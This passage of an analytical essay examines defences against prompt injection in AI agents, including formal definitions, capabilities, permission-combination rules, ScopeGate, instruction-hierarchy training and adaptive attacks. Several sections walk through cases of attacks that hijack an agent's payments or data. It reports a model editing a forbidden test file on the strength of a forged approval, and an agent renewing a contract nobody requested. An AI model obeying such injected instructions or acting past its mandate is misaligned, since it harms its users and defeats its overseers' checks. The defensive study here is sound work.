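4. The service can identify its caller, but it can't determine that an email prompted the payment.

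The user here may well have permission to make payments, in which case checking that permission wouldn't stop the attack. Passing the read-only limit to the second agent would stop it, because summarising invoices never requires paying them. But Ana has asked for payments, so a limit that fits her task would still let the assistant pay the false invoice.

Surapani and colleagues, like David C, apply Hardy's term "confused deputy" to prompt injection as a whole, while Siu and colleagues treat the two separately. The wording matters because a company could add a check on each requester's rights and announce that it had solved its confused deputy problem, even though Ana was no better protected than before.

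### What a check would need to receive

If the three values are too few, a check needs something more, which Siu and colleagues identify in a formal definition of security for agents. Their definition starts from an observation like the one about Ana's two runs. A command to delete the file with a particular ID may be routine cleanup or an attack, depending on who asked for it and why.

They collect everything relevant to such a decision in an execution context, which they write as

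C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *Tr* is the sequence of actions and results so far, *M* is the agent's memory, and *E* is the state of the outside systems. *S* is the set of currently authenticated sources, and *G* is a graph of which sources may access or influence which others. An action is secure in a given context if it has four properties.

- **Task alignment.** The user's objective is one that the agent may pursue, and the agent's actions so far serve it.
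- **Action alignment.** The next action also serves that objective.
- **Source authorization.** The instructions that led to the action came from authenticated sources.
- **Data isolation.** Each piece of information in the action may go to the place where the action sends it.

Testing for these properties requires five functions, which Siu and colleagues call oracles. H_p extracts the objective from the user's prompt. H_Tr gives a yes-or-no judgement on whether the history serves that objective, and H_a does the same for the next action. The function I picks out the inputs that worked as instructions for the action, and L traces each input to its sources. The idea comes from cryptography, where researchers define an ideal component to state what a real one must approximate. Siu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can build these functions perfectly.

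These functions distinguish Ana's two runs. In run A, the objective is to send the auditor the ledger. Forwarding it serves that objective, so H_a returns 1. In run B, the objective is to pay invoices, so H_a returns 0. The function I also identifies the auditor's email, and L traces it to someone who isn't authenticated. This is consistent with the earlier argument because the two runs have the same request but different contexts.

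Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection as a case where both failures occur: an unauthenticated source supplied the instruction, and the action doesn't serve the user's objective. Their cooking assistant can therefore follow a recipe's instruction to bake at 350°F, because baking is what the user wanted, even though the recipe comes from a stranger's website.

The full formula has a flaw, however. To allow for recipes, it counts the source condition as met for a source *s* if

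s ∈ S or H_a = 1

that is, if the source is authenticated or the action serves the user's objective. But action alignment already requires H_a = 1. When an action meets that requirement, it automatically meets the source condition too, and when it doesn't, the formula rejects it anyway. The source condition therefore never changes the result, although Siu and colleagues say that each of the four properties is necessary.

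In one of their own examples, a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients when it reads an instruction on the recipe page to pay with a particular stored card. They call paying with that card a violation, even though the purchase serves the objective, because only the user should choose how to pay. Their formula would allow the payment. Data isolation is unlikely to catch it either, because the assistant can't order the ingredients unless it is allowed to send information from the recipe page to the shop.

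Ana's false invoice gets through in the same way, since paying invoices into the accounts they list is a reasonable reading of her request. Removing the "or" would block the invoice, but it would also stop the assistant from following any recipe. The check needs a record of which source may decide which detail, such as that a recipe may determine the ingredients but not the card. The graph G connects whole sources to one another, so it can't represent such limits.

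The oracles are also hard to approximate. Siu and colleagues describe finding the instructions behind an action as an open problem in interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. They add that their definition treats every input as either an instruction or not, whereas influence comes in degrees. Developers can have another language model judge whether an action serves the objective, but an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

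They do cite some test results in support of the framework. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with injected instructions, the two defences they consider closest to H_a cut successful attacks by 86% and 88%, while defences that approximate only the tracing of instructions and sources cut them by at most 28%. The grouping is questionable, because one of the two stronger defences is a detector for injected text, an odd proxy for a judgement about the user's objective. With that detector, the agent also completed 41.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 69.0%.

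### Is any of this new?

Programs have long misused their users' permissions. Trojan horses, forged web requests and deceived employees all produce requests that pass a correct check.

A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful and, without telling the user, something harmful. Hardy mentions these programs in an aside. His compiler had all the authority of whoever ran it, and he calls the danger of this the "companion problem" to the one in his story. The aside describes Ana's ledger better than the story does, because the permission belongs to the user and the user didn't ask for this use of it. But the old remedy of running an untrusted program with fewer rights relies on someone distrusting it before it starts. Ana's assistant is legitimate software when she starts it, and the auditor's instruction reaches it while it works.

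Cross-site request forgery is an even closer parallel. When someone logs in to a bank's website, the browser stores a small file called a cookie and attaches it to later requests to the bank. If that person then opens a malicious page, the page can make the browser send the bank a request, and the browser attaches the cookie to that request too. *ACLs Don't* traces this attack to the same loss of information between messages. As in run B, the program is not malicious, the permission is the user's, and the attacker's content arrives during ordinary use.

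Websites have a good defence against forged requests. The bank puts a secret value in its own pages and rejects requests that lack it. The malicious page can't read the secret because browsers stop one site's pages from reading another's. An agent's context has no such separation between texts. If Ana's software added a secret to each of her instructions, the model would read it alongside the auditor's email and could attach it to a call that the email prompted.

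A clerk who gets a convincing email from someone posing as an auditor might also forward the ledger, and the mail server would allow that too. Krebs on Security quotes Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, who compares AI support assistants to human support staff because attackers can talk both into giving them access. Stack Overflow's article argues that support staff's discretion had been an unwritten part of the security system, and that a person would have stopped the Instagram attack. That is speculation, and it is weakened by the fact that attackers do deceive support staff.

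The comparison with employees is still useful because companies already plan for clerks' mistakes. They may require a phone call to the supplier before changing its bank account details, or a second signature on a large payment. These controls don't depend on the clerk's judgement, so they can also be used with an assistant. The scale is different, however, because thousands of companies may use the same model. An email that works on one company's assistant will probably work on many others, whereas two clerks may judge the same email differently.

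David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully fixed. He accepts the comparison with Hardy's compiler but argues that the older kind of confused deputy could be repaired, while a language model is "inherently confusable". The history of the compiler and the browser partly supports him. In both cases, engineers found a point where the two kinds of request were still separate and carried that distinction forward to the permission check. Nobody has found a reliable point like that inside a language model.

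His claim is about the model, but an agent also includes ordinary software. That software receives Ana's request before the auditor's email enters the context, so it can keep a copy that the email can't affect. A simple comparison of email addresses would have stopped the attack on the Instagram tool, which also used AI. David C himself recommends relying on conventional software to limit what an agent can do. He advises designers to assume that an attacker could do as much harm as someone with direct access to the agent's tools.

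Surapani and colleagues list three differences between agents and Hardy's compiler. The least convincing is that authority passes through a chain of people, programs and services, since Abadi and colleagues designed their logic in 1993 for requests that pass through several machines. Another is that the attack arrives inside a document or email, while Hardy's user ran the compiler himself. This does distinguish agents from the compiler, but a forged web request also begins with a page that the victim merely opened.

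The remaining difference is that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and are probabilistic. The dependence on the prompt matters more, because even a deterministic model could obey the auditor's email and forward the ledger. A programmer could have found the compiler's flaw by checking every place where it wrote a file, but the same approach for Ana's assistant would require checking every message that anyone might send her, which is impossible.

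## Would narrower permissions or capabilities be enough?

A company can limit the damage from a hijacked agent by giving it fewer permissions, for example by not letting it send email. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) concludes that such limits reduce the harm after an attack succeeds, but don't stop an attacker from steering the agent towards harmful actions it is still allowed to take. Hardy's remedy, the capability, goes further by changing how a program uses the permissions it has.

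### Ambient authority

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that a program exercises without selecting it, and compares it to a door with no keyhole that opens by itself for anyone entitled to enter. A Unix program opens a file by giving the file's name, without presenting a credential. The operating system checks the program's permissions and allows the request if any of them covers the file. Hardy's compiler could overwrite the billing records because its own permission covered the file that the user had named.

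A capability combines the name with the right to use it. With capabilities, the compiler would work like this:

1. The compiler starts with a capability to write to its statistics file.
2. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file, where previously he gave only a name.
3. The compiler uses the first capability for statistics and the second for debugging output.
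4. A user with no right to the billing file has no capability for it, so he has nothing to give the compiler.

The compiler no longer needs a list of sensitive files, which was the weakness of the repairs Hardy rejected.

Miller and colleagues distinguish two properties of such a system. Under "no ambient authority", a program must choose which right it is using each time. Under "no designation without authority", nobody can refer a program to an object without also passing on the right to use it. The second property implies the first and gives stronger protection. With only the first, a carelessly written program could still try every right it holds until one works, which would make it as easy to confuse as the original compiler.

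They also argue that capabilities make least privilege practical. Access control lists usually name accounts, so each program Ana starts gets all of her rights. A capability system can give each running program its own set. Ana could start her assistant with rights to only the invoices, the ledger and the payment service. If she gave it access to the payment service through a small forwarding program, she could later withdraw that right by switching the program off.

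### Capabilities for an agent that reads email

Suppose Ana's assistant holds capabilities for her mailbox, the ledger, outgoing email and payments. The auditor has no capability for the ledger, but when his email mentions "the ledger" in ordinary words, the model picks the capability that matches. The assistant's authority is no longer ambient, since it selects a right for each call, but it does so after reading the auditor's text.

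The assistant could refuse to use any capability that didn't arrive with the request. This would block the auditor's instructions, but it would also block Ana's, because she gives hers in words too. "Pay this month's invoices" contains no capabilities, and she wants the assistant to work out which files and payments it refers to. If she attached the files herself, the files she left out would be protected, but the assistant could still misuse the attached ones on an attacker's instructions.

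Capabilities also do little to control where the assistant sends money or information. They would have stopped Hardy's user, who named a file he had no right to write to. But the sender of the false invoice names his own bank account, and the auditor names his own mailbox, so both could supply a genuine capability if the assistant required one for each destination.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016), prove which attacks capabilities can stop. They use a small programming language in which each storage location has an owner, and code may write to a location only if it has at least the owner's authority. An attacker's code runs with low authority, and a deputy's code runs with high authority. By their definition, a program is free of confused-deputy attacks if at least one of two conditions holds for every location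 the attacker wants to change:

- **No adversary control.** The location ends up with the same value whatever code the attacker runs.
- **Direct adversary write.** The attacker could have written the final value there without the deputy.

The first condition resembles noninterference, and the second exempts cases where the attacker gains nothing by using a deputy. Rajani and colleagues then test capabilities on several short programs.

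| What the deputy does | Do capabilities stop the attack? |
|---|---|
| Writes to whichever location the attacker passes to it, as the compiler did | Yes, because the attacker can't obtain a capability for a protected location |
| Copies a value chosen by the attacker into a protected location | No |
| Writes 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a setting the attacker controls | No |
| Finds a capability for a protected location already in storage and uses it to write the attacker's value | No |

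In the first program, the attacker supplies the reference to the target, while in the others the deputy already has it and the attacker only influences what the deputy writes. Ana's false invoice matches the second program, because the assistant already has the right to make payments and the attacker supplies only the account number. The ledger email is more like the third, since the attacker's text determines whether the assistant sends a message. The proofs cover writing but not reading, so they don't address the loss of the ledger's contents.

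Capabilities do stop every attack in this language if the deputy starts with no capability for the protected locations the attacker wants to change. Rajani and colleagues admit that this restriction makes the language useless for nearly all practical purposes. Ana's assistant, for example, couldn't make payments. To remove the restriction, they track provenance, a record of the sources that influenced each value and each choice the program made. They prove that full tracking stops all the attacks, though it also halts some harmless programs.

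Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tried a related approach on coding agents. Their system, CapScope, keeps a separate list of rights for each agent, covering the folders it may read or change and the commands it may run. The list stays outside the model's context, and the software checks every tool call against it. CapScope sets the overall limits from the developer's request before any agent reads the project's files. When one agent delegates work to another, it can pass on only rights within those limits.

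In one example, the output of a software test contains a false notice with an instruction to replace a security key in the source code. The agent running the tests reads the notice but isn't allowed to edit source code, so the change fails. A second agent on the same job can edit the code, so a single set of permissions for the whole job would have let the attack through.

Bouras and colleagues ran 300 trials on five repair tasks. The injected action took effect in 3 of 75 runs with CapScope and in 33 to 47 of 75 with each of three less restrictive arrangements. The agent completed 68 of 75 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the alternatives, so the extra protection reduced completed repairs little, if at all, on these tasks.

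The model still refers to files by name, so Bouras and colleagues don't claim that CapScope is a full capability system. They also say that an injection can misuse any right held by the agent that reads it. Ana could divide her assistant in the same way, with one agent reading email and another making payments. The email agent couldn't forward the ledger. But the payment agent would still need an account number from the email agent, and that number could come from the false invoice.

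### Limits on combinations

Other proposals restrict which permissions an agent may hold together. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises people who connect their own tools to avoid this combination entirely. He doesn't trust filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is inadequate in web security.

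This advice rules out a lot of useful work. Ana's mailbox contains both private data and text from strangers, so an assistant that reads it couldn't reply to anyone or load outside images, which EchoLeak used to send data out. *ASTELD* (2026) classifies OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own device, as having all three properties by design.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) turns the trifecta into rules that remove forbidden combinations of permissions. It describes an agent that searches the web for a software flaw and checks whether a company's AI training system uses the affected library. The agent may also be able to read the company's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Cutting off internet access for any agent that can reach the weights would block one way of stealing them, but it would also stop this agent from searching the web.

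Avoiding the trifecta addresses only data theft, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). An attacker can still use the false invoice to take Ana's money without receiving any of her data.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

- **A:** The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
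- **C:** The agent can change state or communicate externally. Changing state includes making a payment or editing a file.

An agent may have at most two of these in one session, meaning a period of work that starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three, the agent must work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. An agent may also change which two it has during a session, for example by searching the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

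Paying Ana's invoices requires all three properties. Meta describes how an email assistant could give up or restrict any one of them, and the same options for Ana would look roughly like this:

| Property restricted | Change to Ana's assistant | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads email only from senders she trusts | An attacker may control a trusted supplier's mailbox, and new suppliers go unpaid |
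| B | It has no access to her mailbox, the ledger or the company's bank account | It can't pay the invoices |
| C | It sends money and messages only to approved recipients, or after she confirms | It may pay an approved supplier too much, or she may confirm without checking |

Meta warns that users may confirm actions blindly and that the rule is hard to apply to agents running in the background, because stopping for approval can be disruptive or ineffective. The rule also doesn't cover less serious effects of injection, such as false information in an answer.

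Willison first welcomed the rule as a fix for the trifecta's narrow scope, then added a reservation to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram had marked the combination of untrusted input and the ability to change state as safe, but he pointed out that this pair can cause harm even without access to private data. An agent can also be hard to classify. Cline's issue-sorting agent couldn't change the project's code, so a developer might have concluded that it lacked property B, but the storage it shared with the release job gave it a route to the publishing credentials.

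Automatic enforcement depends on similar judgements. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that software outside the agent record each type of action in a session and refuse any action that would complete a forbidden pair or sequence. The paper proves that this prevents the prohibited outcomes, but only if the list of forbidden combinations is complete. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) defines ten forbidden combinations for add-on skills that people install in agents. Its version of the trifecta covers access to credentials and files and the ability to send data out. It omits exposure to untrusted content, because that depends on how someone uses the skills and doesn't appear in the skills' permissions.

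### Which tools, and with which values?

A payment agent could still exist in some form under all these limits, and someone would have to decide which payments it may make. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) separates this decision from the choice of tools, which it calls "capability gating", using "capability" loosely to mean something an agent can do. Per-call authorization then decides whether a particular call may go ahead with the values it contains.

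Many systems also check the format of a call, which is a weaker test. A payment tool might require an amount in digits and an account number in the right form. The attacker's account number passes that test as easily as the supplier's.

Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents to see what happens by default after a model produces a tool call.

- **LangChain and LangGraph** find the tool the model named, usually check the format of the arguments, and run it. Developers can attach code that observes the call or add a step for human approval, but no default check can veto the call because of its values.
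- **LlamaIndex** checks that the named tool exists and then runs it with the model's arguments.
- **The Stripe Agent Toolkit**, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe, lets developers restrict the available actions and the powers of the access key. Within those limits, it passes on the model's choice of amount, customer and other payment details.

All three limit which tools an agent can use, but none authorizes the argument values by default. Mellafe Zuvic presents this as a gap developers have to fill, not a newly discovered vulnerability. He didn't test any live service or examine Stripe's own servers, which might apply further checks.

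The gap matters most if models often attempt unauthorized calls. A companion test of 27 models used injections that presented a dangerous action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action in 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models. Individual results ranged from GPT-4o mini, which attempted it every time, to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which never did. The test had no confidence intervals for the difference between the groups. Mellafe Zuvic also inferred from price which models companies were likely to use for high-volume work.

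In separate comparisons, the wording of the injection greatly affected how often models attempted the action. One model, GLM-4.7, did so in 28.3% of trials when the instruction was crude and in every trial when it seemed to serve the task. These figures count attempts in a closed test environment, not successful thefts.

### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, is a reference monitor between the model and the tools. An operator writes the policy in advance, and no part of it may come from a model's output. For each call, ScopeGate goes through five stages:

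1. **Scope.** The tool must appear in the policy.
2. **Authorization.** Each restricted argument must have an approved value. If *k* is an argument, such as the destination account, and A_k is its list of approved values, then args[k] ∈ A_k must hold.
3. **Money ceiling.** A payment must be an ordinary finite number between zero and a fixed maximum.
4. **Idempotency.** Where the policy requires it, the call must come with a trusted key that identifies the request, which limits repeated payments.
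5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate refuses any call that fails a stage or causes an error.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with a fixed tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated payment system. ScopeGate refused the same call at the second stage because the new account wasn't on the approved list.

It also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set of bypass attempts, which included account names with invisible characters, lookalike letters and values of the wrong type. These tests had exposed a bug in an earlier version. A special value meaning "not a number" got past the money ceiling because the program only checked whether the amount was too large, and that comparison is always false for this value.

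In an adaptive test, a language model acting as the attacker received ScopeGate's reasons for refusal and revised its attempts over 40 rounds. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

These results come from one independent author who wrote both the defence and the attacks, and every payment was simulated. An account that isn't on the list should always fail a correct comparison with the list, so the attacks mainly test the code for mistakes. They don't show whether an operator can write a good list. Mellafe Zuvic reports no wrongful refusals in ten legitimate trials, but ten is too few to show how often a fixed list would block real work.

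For Ana's false invoice, ScopeGate is a clear improvement. If the company's list contains the supplier's old account and not the new one, the payment fails even if the invoice completely fools the model. None of the earlier measures would have stopped the payment without a similar list or Ana's own approval.

However, the same check also blocks the payment when a supplier really does change banks. Someone then has to update the list, and if that person copies the new number from the invoice, the attacker has fooled them instead of the agent. The company would still need to confirm the change by phone, as it would if a clerk handled the payment. A fixed list also can't distinguish Ana's two runs with the auditor, because his address is the same in both.

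The published algorithm also checks each argument separately, so it can't require that a particular supplier's money go to that supplier's account. If two suppliers are on the list, one could send an email that diverts the other's payment to his own account, and the algorithm would approve every value in the call. An operator could prevent this by listing suppliers and accounts as pairs, but a dishonest supplier could still inflate his own bill up to the ceiling.

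OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker. An agent processing invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to expire and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted. But renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. A longer list of approved vendors and amounts wouldn't prevent this, because the same payment would be fine if the company had asked for the renewal.

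## Can the model be trained to know whose instructions count?

A list of approved accounts blocks Ana's false invoice, but someone has to write and maintain one for every tool. Model developers have been working on a more general remedy, which is to mark each piece of text in the context with its source and train the model to give some sources priority over others. If this worked perfectly, Ana's assistant would read the auditor's email, ignore the instruction in it and go on paying invoices, and neither her bank nor her mail server would have to change.

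### Marking outside text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, worked on the marking. In their method, ordinary software alters outside text before the model reads it, and the developer's instructions explain the alteration. They tried three versions:

- **Delimiting** puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
- **Datamarking** puts a special character between all the words, so the signal continues through a long document.
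- **Encoding** rewrites the text in a scheme such as base64, which turns it into a string of letters and digits that capable models can still read.

The test used 1,000 documents, each with an instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. Without protection, GPT-3.5-Turbo followed the instruction more than half the time when summarising. Telling it to ignore instructions in the document barely helped. Adding delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at its ordinary tasks, so Hines and colleagues recommend it only for stronger models.

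An attacker who learns which delimiter a company uses can type it into an email and continue as if the outside text had ended. Datamarking and encoding are harder to fake, because software can strip the datamarking character from incoming mail, and encoding scrambles any symbols the attacker adds. But the model still decodes and reads the attacker's sentence. The keyword test was also easy, because a demand to print one word is out of place in a summary.

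### Training the model to rank its sources

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposes training the model to give the developer's message the highest priority, followed by the user's message, the model's own earlier output and, last, tool results. It compares a model without this training to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with full control of the machine.

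The model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is "aligned", meaning that it serves the same goal as the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore an instruction that opposes those goals or has nothing to do with them. A car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it shouldn't agree to sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues built training examples of each kind:

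1. For aligned instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts and placed the parts at different ranks. They trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once.
2. For the other kind, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.
3. For web pages, they trained a second model to write misleading instructions and insert them into search results. The first model learned to answer as if the insertions weren't there.

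"The Instruction Hierarchy" applies this training to GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's defence against people extracting the developer's message improved by 63%, and it resisted some kinds of attack that the training had left out, though it also refused some harmless requests. For web pages and tool results, the paper makes the simplifying assumption that every instruction found there is misaligned. Taken literally, that would stop a cooking assistant from following a recipe it found on a web page.

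The main successor at OpenAI is *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a training set for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries responses and is rewarded for good ones. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes three ways such training goes wrong. The model may rank the instructions correctly but fail because they are hard to carry out. If another model grades the answers, the grader makes mistakes. And a model can learn to score well by refusing everything.

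The training tasks are therefore simple. A high-ranked message might tell the model to answer only "yes" or "no", a lower-ranked message is written to make it break that rule, and a short program checks the answer. The researchers also kept generating new attacks as the model improved during training. GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of robustness rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its rate of unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. However, the model became less useful in general, with its win rate in chat against an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

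Other researchers have changed the number of ranks or the way training data is made. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, adding the platform's rules at the top and a layer of per-user settings, which gives the model ten pairs of ranks to learn. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) lets developers attach a privilege number to any stretch of text, even within one message. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) generates training pairs by having Python programs carry out two competing instructions, so no model has to write or grade the answers.

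*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require training the model. Software finds the parts of a running model where lower-ranked text outweighs higher-ranked text, then adjusts the stored values to reverse this. In controlled tests with conflicting instructions, compliance with the higher-ranked one rose from under 18% to as much as 92%. The low starting point also matters because developers already rely on models to respect these ranks.

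### The model as judge of authority

With a trained hierarchy, the model decides whose request is valid, which is an authorization decision. A reference monitor makes such decisions where the requester can't tamper with them, but the model makes them while reading the attacker's text, which can include arguments for why the instruction should count. The comparison with kernel mode fails here because kernel mode is a state of the processor, which a program can't enter by argument.

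The model also depends on other software to label the text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training makes a wrong label more dangerous, because the model has learned to give text with a privileged label more influence. Even a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would have ranked the bug-report titles in Cline's instructions equally with the developers' own words.

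Even with correct labels, ranking sources leaves a lot undecided. Under the five-level rule, the model follows the higher-ranked instruction if two conflict and follows both if they are compatible. The assistant can pay the invoices and also forward the ledger, so under this rule it would do both. Wallace and colleagues avoid this by also rejecting unrelated instructions, such as the one to forward the ledger. But the account number on the false invoice is related to Ana's task and helps to complete it, so neither rule gives the model a reason to reject it. This may partly explain why the injection-trained model that Gong and colleagues tested resisted crude attacks much better than attacks that altered a detail.

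In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested how current models respond to a forged permission. Each of seven software-repair tasks was impossible to complete without editing a test file that the agent had been told not to change. In one condition, a lower-ranked message falsely claimed that someone with authority had approved the edit. Claude Fable 5.1 never made the edit, and it cited the claim's source in its reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol made the edit in two of seven runs when it had a full set of editing tools, and in none of seven when editing was more laborious. It never made the edit without the forged message.

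With so few runs, the difference between the two sets of tools could be chance. If it is real, the forged permission worked better when the edit was easier to make, though ease has no bearing on whether anyone had granted permission. Fable answered correctly each time, but its answer was also a judgement about text, made by a component that the text could influence.

### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

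Hines and colleagues tested their defence against attacks written in advance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such tests reveal little, because a real attacker can study a defence and revise the attack. They tailored attacks to each of twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores how close each came to working, and uses the scores to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model proposes the candidates and is trained on the scores by reinforcement learning. Another version evolves the candidates, with a language model suggesting mutations, and a third uses the target model's internal calculations. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break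 defences by hand.

| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wording or marks in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ, Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter for suspicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
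| A hidden check the attacker doesn't know | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
| | Data Sentinel | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |

Fixed attacks had succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time against the two prompt-based defences in the top row, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly defend against jailbreaks, in which users try to get prohibited answers, but the other ten defences concern injection. Many of the successful texts looked harmless, presenting the attacker's action as a company policy or as a step the user's task required. A filter strict enough to catch them would also stop a lot of genuine mail. Where the automated search and the human competitors attacked the same scenarios, the search succeeded in 69% of them and the competitors, as a group, succeeded in all of them.

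Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing eight defences with success rates above 50%.

The twelve results don't show how much it would cost a criminal to break each defence, because Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers a lot of computing power and tested only whether it could be done. The 95% figure for Spotlighting may not apply to encoding, since they describe the method as using delimiters, the version Hines and colleagues advise against. Nasr and colleagues also mention an exception from earlier work on image recognition, where training did make models robust if researchers kept optimising the attacks throughout. OpenAI's recent training follows that approach.

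### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learned by self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which publishes the model's safety test results, reports that indirect attacks from the GPT-Red tests succeed against GPT-6 Astra 0.21% of the time per query, down from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but it was measured against the kind of attacker the model had trained on.

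The security company Gray Swan runs competitions in which people attack agents, and developers replay the best attacks on new models. OpenAI reports results from these tests, as does Anthropic in its system card for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic also reports results from a coding test in which an automated attacker gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios.

| Test | Model | Attempts allowed | Attacker's success |
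|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 0.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 2.0% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 3.1% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| Coding, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, reasoning before it acts | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
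| | The same, with filters on tool results | 200 per scenario | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |

These figures don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on OpenAI's set of attacks than on Anthropic's, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty. Some developers have no published figures to compare. When VentureBeat compared safety documents in 2026, it found no published injection test for Google's Gemini 3 models.

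The tests also don't fully meet the standard set by Nasr and colleagues. The Gray Swan attacks came from earlier competitions, and the coding attacker had practised on earlier models, so neither could be adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic argues that its coding test favours the attacker in other ways, because a real attacker wouldn't know the exact scenario and would risk detection over 200 attempts.

The best result so far is for agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real conditions, zero failures in 129 would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%, and an attacker wouldn't choose scenarios at random.

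### From one attempt to two hundred

A success rate per attempt sounds reassuring when it is small, but attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. It passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

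Real attempts are rarely independent. At the 0.56% attack success rate against Opus 5 in the coding test, the formula predicts at least one success in 67% of scenarios, or 27 of the 40, but the attacker succeeded in 13. An older model shows the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

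The likely explanation is that some situations are much more vulnerable than others. In an extreme case, an average success rate of 0.5% could mean that the attack always works in one situation in 200 and never in the rest. Repeating the attack in the same situation would then not help, but anyone who found the vulnerable one would succeed on the first try. In the coding test, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, all of them in 13 scenarios. In each of the other 27, all 200 attempts failed.

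The formula can also underestimate the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure has better odds on the hundredth attempt than on the first. He can also practice on his own copy of the assistant, where Ana won't see his failures, and send her only the version that worked. Attempts on different companies that use the same model aren't independent. At a success rate of 0.2%, an email sent to 1,000 companies might fool none of them instead of about two, and a better-chosen email might fool most.

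### What a low rate is worth

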